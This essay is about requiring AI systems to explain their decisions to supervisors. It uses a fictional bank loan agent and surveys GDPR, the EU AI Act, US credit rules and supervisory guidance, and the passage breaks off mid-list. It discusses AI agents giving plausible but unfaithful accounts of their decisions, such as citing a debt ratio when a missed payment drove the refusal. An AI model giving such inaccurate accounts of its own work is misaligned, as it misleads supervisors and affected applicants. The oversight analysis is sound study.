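# Explanation on Demand as a Supervisory Requirement for AI Systems: What a Structured Account of a Decision Can and Cannot Show

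## What it means to ask an AI system why it decided something

Explanation on demand is a duty to give a supervisor, on request, an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. Data protection and AI laws increasingly call for explanations of some kind, and some proposals would let a regulator question the system directly and receive its answer in fixed fields. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Systems built on language models contain no such list of rules, and researchers, lawyers and regulators disagree about what would count as an explanation of their outputs.

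Suppose a bank lets an AI agent decide personal loan applications. One applicant's debt payments take 48% of her income, and she missed a credit card payment eight months ago. The bank's lending policy caps debt payments at 45% of income and does not treat a single missed payment as grounds for refusal. The agent refuses the loan, sends her a letter and closes the file without any employee looking at it. Some months later, the bank's supervisor pulls the file and asks why the agent refused the loan.

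The bank is fictional, but supervisors are preparing for cases like it. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarizes a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026). According to the summary, the review's main message is that AI is shifting from a back-office tool to a more autonomous layer in regulated financial services.

### How the agent reaches a decision

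An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), an agent adds three abilities to the model. It chooses how to reach a goal its user has set, it can use tools and other AI systems, and it acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. Here the bank has set the goal of deciding applications under the lending policy and left the agent to choose the steps.

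The language model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which were fixed during training before the bank adopted the system and are the same for every applicant. The text the model receives changes from case to case. It contains the bank's instructions, the lending policy and the application form. The model uses this text to compute a probability for each possible next word fragment. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The output usually includes reasoning before the answer, called the chain of thought. It also includes tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. One call fetches the credit report, and the software adds the result to the text, where it influences everything the model generates afterwards. The last call records the refusal and sends the letter.

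The bank's software can log all this. In the design of *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), each record holds a timestamp, the type of decision, the inputs, the reasoning trace and the outcome. A bank would also want the model version and any human approvals. The software keeps these records only if someone designs it to. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions, although we expect human decision-makers to retain what they need for a later explanation, such as a doctor defending a diagnosis in court.

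When the supervisor's question arrives, the computation behind the refusal has been over for months and has left no trace in the weights. If the bank passes the question on to the agent, the model starts a new run on a text made up of the question and whatever part of the log the bank includes. If the provider (the company that developed the model) has replaced it in the meantime, the weights differ too. Reed and colleagues describe a generative model's precise response as unpredictable and irreproducible, so rerunning the original file may not even produce a refusal. A bank that has kept the exact model version and the full input can at least repeat the run many times and count the refusals. Whether the model has better access to the causes of its earlier output than an outsider with the same log is a separate question about introspection.

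### Four things "why" can ask for

The supervisor could be asking what caused the output, what justifies it under the bank's rules, what change would have reversed it, or who is answerable for it. These questions have different answers in this case, and an honest answer to one can mislead someone who meant another.

To investigate the cause of the refusal, suppose the bank runs the applicant's file a hundred times with one detail changed. When it deletes the missed payment, the agent approves in ninety runs, although her debt ratio of 48% breaks the policy. When it lowers the ratio to 40% but keeps the missed payment, the agent still refuses almost every time. The missed payment therefore appears to have caused the refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended this kind of probing and stressed that it doesn't require access to the system's inner workings. To learn whether race affected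 a loan decision, for example, an investigator can change only the race and compare the outcomes. They also counted reproducibility among the strengths of AI systems. That advantage is weaker when an agent generates its words by random sampling, because the probe then produces frequencies instead of a yes or no. The reruns show which details tend to change this model's decisions on files like hers, but the run that refused her may have been atypical.

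A justification is much easier to give. The policy sets a limit of 45, and 48 is over it. This is true whatever the model computed, and anyone with the policy and the application form could write it down without having seen the agent.

In some systems, the rule cited to explain a decision is also what caused it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses under written policies, each with a penalty for breaking it. An understaffed shift adds five points plus one for every missing nurse, and the program looks for the schedule with the fewest points. It explains an assignment by working out which undesirable event would have followed without it. Citing the policy is a fair account of the cause here, because the program uses the policy to choose the schedule. In the bank's agent, by contrast, the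 lending policy is a document given to the model, which may apply it, apply it loosely, or reach the same result another way.

The applicant probably cares most about what would have reversed the decision. If the letter names the debt ratio, she may spend a year paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again because the missed payment is still on file. Here the missed payment caused the refusal, and removing it would have reversed the decision. But if either the debt ratio or the missed payment had been enough for a refusal, changing only one would not have reversed it, though both contributed. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, also want explanations to indicate how far they generalise. In their loan example, salary may be the key factor only while certain other factors stay within certain limits.

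The word "why" is also ambiguous about which alternative the question has in mind. Merhout and Inclezan quote the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The missed payment explains why the agent refused the loan rather than approving it, but not why it closed the file rather than sending it to a human underwriter. The second contrast may matter more to a supervisor.

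When a bank lets an AI system make decisions without manual review, the bank has to explain why it allowed this. *XABPs* (2025), a framework for explaining automated business processes, separates the question of why an AI component made a decision from questions such as why the process may bypass manual review. The evidence for the bank's answer, if it exists, is in contracts, committee minutes and permission settings. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes financial firms that introduce an agent as decision support and then gradually relax the confirmation requirements until it acts alone under controls meant for a cautious pilot. The product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, but when somebody challenges a decision, none of them can reconstruct who authorised the action.

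Besides the bank, the chain includes the provider and any firms that adapted the model for lending. Reed and colleagues argue that nobody along this chain has a complete picture of the system, but that has not worked as an excuse. They describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, then argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

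In *The Mills Review* for the Financial Conduct Authority, Mills writes that regulators and consumers have to understand "what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result", a sentence that Reed and colleagues quote. That sentence does not mention what happened inside the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) divides an auditor's question into three parts: why a step ran at that point, what evidence the agent considered and how it reached its judgment, and whether the formal rules were met. It finds that no single technique covers all three. Process records and rule checks can establish when the step ran and whether it complied. For the judgment, the auditor has to rely partly on the model's written rationale, which the paper treats as a reconstruction after the fact that may misrepresent the computation.

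### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the bank does ask the agent the supervisor's question, and it replies that the debt ratio of 48% exceeded the policy limit of 45%. The numbers are right and the rule exists, so most supervisors would close the file. But if the reruns are a good guide, the reply gives the wrong cause for the decision.

The usual terms for this come from research on interpreting language-processing models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces human readers, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces one for each of the model's decisions. Its explanations can be plausible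 without any guarantee that they are faithful. Conversely, if the bank's refusal depended on where the word "late" appeared in the credit report, a faithful explanation would look like a malfunction, and few readers would accept it as a reason.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well without being faithful to how the model produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could match its predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the first model never used race. Likewise, "the agent refuses above 45%" might fit nearly all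 of the bank's files and still be wrong about what causes the agent to refuse.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences depend on it, as when a judge mistakes the explanation of a reoffending score for the model's real reasoning. Winikoff and colleagues hold that an invented explanation can be worse than none. This seems right for supervision, because a supervisor who is given a convincing false answer stops looking when they would otherwise have continued.

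A supervisor cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation reflects how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge this faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They support this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights the supposedly important words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour, for instance from deleting the inputs that an explanation names and checking whether the output changes.

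Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model. Both views have some merit at the bank. A supervisor who samples a thousand refusals to look for patterns could probably work with a known error rate, but an applicant has only one refusal and cannot tell whether the explanation for it is wrong.

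### One output or the whole system

A bank can also answer a question about one refusal by describing the system. It could hand over the agent's training data, error rates and list of tools, and the supervisor would still not know why this applicant was refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that we can explain how to bake a cake by laying out the rules without reference to any particular cake, but a person who asks about a decision generally wants the reasons for that outcome. Researchers call an account of a single output a local explanation and an account of the system's general behaviour a global one.

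A perfect account of why an AI agent refused a loan applicant with one missed payment would not show whether it treats others who have missed one payment the same way. Loan officers' decisions raise the same issue. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to show, among other things, why two similar-looking cases came out differently, which requires records of at least two cases. Detecting bias may require thousands, since some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate. Aggregate figures, however, cannot settle what went wrong in a particular case.

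With simple models, one document can serve both purposes. In a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs to give a probability, the weights describe the model's behaviour on every application, and multiplying them by one applicant's figures shows what each input contributed to her score. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them corresponds to "debt ratio", so the bank cannot get either account directly from them.

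### The NIST principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out what a system needs in order to count as explainable:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand its explanations.
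- Explanation accuracy: an explanation correctly reflects why the system generated the output, or how its process works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The agent's reply about the debt ratio is meaningful and meets the explanation principle, which sets no standard of quality. It fails only on explanation accuracy, NIST's counterpart to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct. The refusal was correct under the bank's policy, but the explanation for it was wrong. Phillips and colleagues also warn that accuracy and meaning can conflict, because an explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be useful only to a specialist. A supervisor and an applicant may therefore need different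 explanations of the same refusal.

Knowledge limits concern cases that a system should not decide. NIST gives the example of a bird-identification program that is shown a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurred to identify. The bank's equivalent might be an applicant with foreign income and documents unlike any in the agent's tests. That applicant's file ought to go to a human.

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its own output. Language models now do this routinely, which is why questioning a system directly looks practical. But the fluency of their answers is not evidence that the explanations are accurate.

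There are three positions on how a supervisor should get a useful answer. Supporters of explanation on demand want an account of the particular output whenever the supervisor asks. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would have a separate explanation system produce this account, and would hold AI systems to roughly the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans. Others would rely on records, tests and monitoring. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects compliance for multi-step agents to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought, and Reed and colleagues want supervisors to observe systems while they run. Rudin would change the model instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that no one use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless the deployer, here the bank, can prove that no interpretable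 model reaches similar accuracy.

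## What supervisors can already demand

The supervisor and the applicant already have legal powers to ask why the agent refused the loan. Nearly all of these powers apply to the bank, which can use the agent to draft a reply but remains responsible for what it says. The rules differ in who may ask and how much the bank must disclose, and few set any standard for how faithful the explanation must be.

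### What the applicant can ask for

If the bank is in the EU, the applicant's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

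Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have an individual decision explained to them. The preamble mentions "an explanation of the decision", but a preamble does not create rights by itself. The leading case is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

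The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in terms that person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the score it gave CK and the actual assessment.

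The phrase "actually applied" is about as close as European law comes to requiring a faithful explanation. If the bank tells its applicant that the debt ratio was the reason, although its reruns point to the missed payment, it has described a procedure that its agent probably did not apply. Telling her that the agent would most likely have approved her without the missed payment seems much closer to what the Court wants. It is harder to say what would count as the "principles" applied by a language model. The Vienna court appointed an expert who could ask for the mathematical formula behind CK's score, but the bank has no such formula for its agent. Under the judgment, the bank cannot plead that its system is too complicated, so either courts will accept fairly modest explanations of language models or some banks will be unable to use these models lawfully for this purpose.

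CK also wanted to be able to check what she was told. The Vienna court's expert thought that she needed the formula, the values assigned to her, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought that the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The Vienna court feared that without a way to check, any company could supply false information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list of requirements. It requires the explanation to describe what happened, but it did not say that the person must receive enough material to test it.

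A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR rules this out. An authority may therefore see evidence that the applicant never sees. Article 58 of the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

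Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* provides another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would probably take precedence for a fully automated refusal.

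Article 86 seems to require less than the Court of Justice did. The bank could explain that the agent decided alone and that the applicant's debt ratio was over the limit. The bank's lawyer would argue that the ratio is a main element of the decision because the policy makes it decisive, while the applicant's lawyer would argue that it played hardly any part. The article's wording could refer to either what justified the decision or what caused it, and a court would have to choose.

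### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Many guides to the Act still give the old date. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Credit assessment is one of those uses, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products that EU product safety law covers, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

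Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the amended Article 113, provisions without their own date still apply from 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation is formally already in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a lending system high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The more natural reading is that the applicant cannot use Article 86 against the bank before December 2027. A court might instead decide that a mention in Annex III is enough, since Article 86 refers directly to that annex.

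The wait may be longer for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system in service before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. If the bank's agent started work in 2026 and its design stayed the same, an applicant refused in 2028 might still have no right under Article 86. If the bank had replaced the underlying language model, that right could depend on whether the replacement counts as a significant change of design. It probably should, because the new model may produce different decisions on the same files. The applicant's rights under the GDPR do not depend on any of these dates.

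### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, a rejected credit applicant often gets reasons without asking. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires the lender to notify her of the refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It cannot just say that she failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

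This is a fairly demanding standard of accuracy for a very short explanation. The bank's letter about the debt ratio would fail it if the missed payment was the principal reason. A letter that named the missed payment would pass, even if it didn't explain how the model weighed that payment.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03 it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse a vague or missing reason. It added that a lender using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate how accurately they approximate the model, which the bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when that was not the real one. Both circulars interpret Regulation B and add no duties to it, so lenders would still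 have to name the true reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars. Without the 2022 circular, however, they would lose an unusually direct official warning about post-hoc methods.

### What authorities can ask for under the AI Act

The AI Act relies on records more than on explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that others can trace how the systems operated. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

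Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric identification systems. For a lending agent, it states only the purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. A bank could therefore comply without keeping the full text that the model received, which it would need to rerun the application.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties. For AI that banks use in their financial services, this is normally the authority that already supervises the bank. Under Article 74, the authority can have full access to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system. Where appropriate, it can get this access remotely through an application programming interface, which lets one program request data from another. Article 74 does not provide for questioning the AI system through this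 interface.

An authority can get access to source code only if it makes a reasoned request, shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has exhausted the tests and audits it can do with data and documents, or found them insufficient. The code of the bank's agent would show which tools the agent could call and what checks ran before it sent the letter, but not why the model refused, since that depends on the weights and the text of the application. Article 74, like Article 86, is not among the postponed provisions, but an authority can enforce little against a lending system until the high-risk requirements take effect.

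The Omnibus gave more explicit powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI. The AI Office can now order operators, such as providers and deployers, to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It can also order them to retain data and documents, and it can question staff during an inspection. The AI Office still relies on the operator to give the explanation.

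An operator risks a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to the AI Office. If it fails to answer correctly and completely during an inspection the AI Office has ordered, it can also face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day. Although these rules don't address faithfulness as researchers measure it, an operator that forwarded its agent's confident but wrong account of a decision would be supplying incorrect information. It therefore has good reason to test the account first.

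These powers cover AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. They also cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They do not cover systems that a bank provides for its own financial services. If the bank built its own agent, it would therefore answer to its national supervisor.

### What bank supervisors expect

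Bank supervisors can already examine a bank's files and question its managers about its loans under their ordinary powers, without relying on the AI Act. Their expectations about AI come mostly from guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed supervisory guidance on banks' models from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the guidelines explicitly mentioned explainability. The others implied it through more general duties. A bank has to document a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and people who did not develop the model have to assess whether it is conceptually sound. Under many of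 the guidelines, directors and senior managers are also expected to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them.

The bank in the example could document its agent's instructions, tools and test results, but not how the model weighs a missed payment, because nobody wrote that logic down. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a strict requirement to explain how a model arrived at an outcome may not suit models with billions of parameters. They also warn that the reasons newer reasoning models give may not reflect how those models reach their conclusions.

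Authorities define explainability differently. The paper quotes US agencies, which define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Neither definition includes a measure of how closely an explanation must match the computation.

The guidelines apply most strictly to the riskiest models, and a model counts as riskier if nobody can explain it. Explanations therefore become most important for the models that are hardest to explain, an effect that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

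The paper proposes allowing exceptions to deal with this. Banks would normally use inherently explainable models for decisions in critical activities, or at least apply sufficiently informative explanation techniques to black boxes. They would set an explainability standard for each kind of use and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing the two in varied scenarios. A model that fell slightly short of the standard could still be acceptable if it performed clearly and significantly better. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic halts in extreme conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit their use or set a stricter floor under the results.

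This is a reasonable compromise for a supervisor who mainly worries about the bank's losses. If a complex model predicts defaults much better than a simple one, the bank may be safer using it even though nobody can fully explain it. The argument is weaker for the refused applicant, who gains nothing from the model's average accuracy if her own refusal was a mistake. In addition, a waiver from the supervisor would not release a bank in the EU from its duty to her under the GDPR.

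The International Association of Insurance Supervisors takes a similar position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that it wants insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' outcomes, especially where consumers or solvency are at stake. An insurer that cannot reach the desired level of explainability should consider guardrails and human oversight instead.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. According to a summary on Mondaq, it shows what supervisors may ask and want to see. They would look at how complex the system is, how closely humans oversee it and how much harm it could do to clients, the market or the firm. IOSCO distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from systems that only advise to systems that act without any human. The bank's agent would be at the last level, which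 IOSCO calls "human-out-of-the-loop". IOSCO says generative AI may be difficult to understand and explain, and that complex systems can make it harder to find the root cause of an incident. It says supervisors should examine recordkeeping, among other areas, and holds firms responsible for their services whatever technology they use.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has gone further than most in making explanation part of model validation. In its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23 on model risk, the office expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model. The final guideline takes effect in May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.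 Checking that stakeholders can understand a model tests whether an explanation is meaningful, but a bank would need separate evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles for AI in finance include channels for customers to inquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal them and request a review. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the same authority found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. A customer could therefore get a human review of a loan refusal even if nobody could reliably say why the model had produced it. A customer who wants the loan may benefit more from a competent review than from an explanation.

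### When the provider has the evidence

The bank must provide the explanation, but another company may hold much of the evidence for it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped a particular result.

Suppose the bank uses a model that runs on the provider's servers. The bank's log contains the application form and the refusal but not the model version, and the provider has since replaced the model. The bank can no longer do the reruns that would have been its best evidence about the cause. It can test the current model, but it may learn little about the one that refused the applicant.

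The problem seems to be common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Regulators have responded differently. The 2011 US guidance suggested that banks with limited information might rely more on benchmarks and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs change with inputs. Japan's principles accept that validation may have to use the best information available. The United Arab Emirates is stricter and says that a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Read literally, this rule would exclude almost every large language model. The American and Japanese approaches would let the bank use one, but its explanations would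 then rest largely on testing the model from outside.

The GDPR sometimes puts the duty to explain on the company that has the evidence. The phone operator refused CK her contract, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had calculated her score. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the earlier SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet.

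The ruling in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet probably would not help the bank's applicant against the company that developed the language model. Dun & Bradstreet assessed CK with its own method, whereas a model provider typically supplies a general tool and processes the application on the bank's instructions. That makes the bank the controller, which must answer requests under Article 15. The data protection authority can also demand information from processors under Article 58, so it could go directly to a provider that handled the applicant's data for the bank.

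Under the AI Act, a company that supplies components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of finable offences. But the bank may itself be the provider, because a company that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use, such as deciding loans, takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system. The supervisor would then ask the bank for training datasets that only the model's developer has. The developer must give companies that build on its model some documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, but this describes the model in general and would not explain a particular loan refusal.

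If the bank instead bought a finished agent from the company that developed the model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national supervisor would supervise the bank. A national authority that has well-founded reasons to suspect the developer of an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. When an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 also lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information.

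Both routes are for investigating compliance with the AI Act. A supervisor who suspects no breach and only wants to know why the agent refused one applicant would depend on the bank's contract with the provider. To allow the reruns in this example, the contract would have to guarantee a record of the exact model version and continued access to that version after the provider replaces it.

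## The case for questioning AI systems through a standard interface

When the supervisor asks about the refused loan today, the bank's employees find the file, decide what the log shows and write a reply. Another bank would answer the same question in a different format, perhaps from a less detailed log. Explanation on demand could replace these written replies with an interface that every deployer has to provide. The supervisor's software would send the interface a decision number and receive a structured account, an explanation in fixed fields such as inputs, model version, actions, rules applied, stated reasons and confidence.

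The case for questioning AI systems rests on software's ability to keep an exact record of what went into a decision. A bank can run the same loan file again with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer explaining an old refusal has to rely on memory, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate about their reasons after the fact. People also respond to social pressure. The law does not make juries explain themselves, partly because public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to protect AI systems in this way, although language models weaken that argument somewhat, since the wording of a question can change their answers. They would hold AI systems to the human standard so that nobody can use software to avoid accountability.

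A supervisor could query the interface directly and receive a reply that no employee had written, or the bank could run the query and pass on the result. Published designs for direct questioning seem to be rare. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) comes fairly close, with a proposal to let a regulator's software query a financial firm's systems, but the software would receive anonymised totals and not the reasons for one decision. Most other designs have the firm answer, or provide records from which investigators work out the answer themselves.

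### How the idea developed

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes an input *x*, here the loan file, and produces an output *ŷ*. The explanation system takes the same *x* and produces a human-readable rule and the output *ỹ* that the rule predicts. The explanation is locally faithful if *ŷ* and *ỹ* agree on this file and on files that differ slightly from it.

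At the bank, the rule "the agent refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 45%" correctly predicts the refusal. But it also predicts an approval at 40%, and the agent still refused almost every time the bank reran the case at that ratio. The rule "the agent refuses anyone with a recent missed payment" is much better because it fits both the original refusal and most of the reruns. A regulator could require explanations to match the system in a set proportion of cases and let the system use more complicated logic in the rest.

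To prepare for this, designers have to list the terms people may ask about, such as income or age, and store the data from each decision. If a lawsuit later raises a factor that nobody anticipated, the explanation system may have no answer. For example, it cannot find stand-ins for age in the data if nobody recorded age. A language model will still produce an answer about age, because it accepts any question in plain words, but the bank would need the ages to check that answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued for this design but did not build it.

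Robotics researchers started with accident investigation. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it would continuously record timestamped sensor data, commands to the robot's moving parts and relevant internal data, and should also record the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible if a programmer wrote the reasoning steps. But a language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, and the supervisor could not tell from a recording of them alone why the agent refused the loan.

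The recorder would also overwrite its oldest data. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, which is enough to investigate a crash. A loan applicant may complain months later, so a bank would have to keep its records much longer.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for the ethical black box, a data recorder for robots, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested one in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Some volunteers acted out the accident, one of them wearing the exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewing them and using their testimony and the robot's recorded data to work out an explanation.

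The engineering association IEEE went further and included questions to the machine itself. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard IEEE 7001-2021, which covers autonomous systems in general, including software that recommends loans. The draft rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot reaches level 3 for users if it has a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 if it can say what it would do in a situation the user describes. Accident investigators get recordings and logs, which at level 4 must include the reasons for high-level decisions. Certifiers and regulators get documents, and at higher levels may also get source code and test materials, but the paper does not mention a "why" function for them.

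In 2021 the "why" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics. The working group set such levels to push designers beyond current practice. It also discussed whether an explanation was preferable to a plain log, since an explanation adds the system's own interpretation, which may contain errors. The draft defines transparency as honest information, but assessors only test whether a feature is present, so a robot that answered every "why" question fluently but wrongly might be hard to catch. The paper applies the draft to a fictional robot teddy bear and a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals, neither of which has a "why" function.

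### Recent designs for AI agents

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, a file that software assembles for each of an agent's decisions. It contains:

- a summary of the agent's plan, including options it rejected
- references to the evidence it retrieved
- the inputs, outputs and errors of its tools
- any guardrails it triggered and any disparities between groups
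- estimates of the energy and computing it used
- signatures and timestamps.

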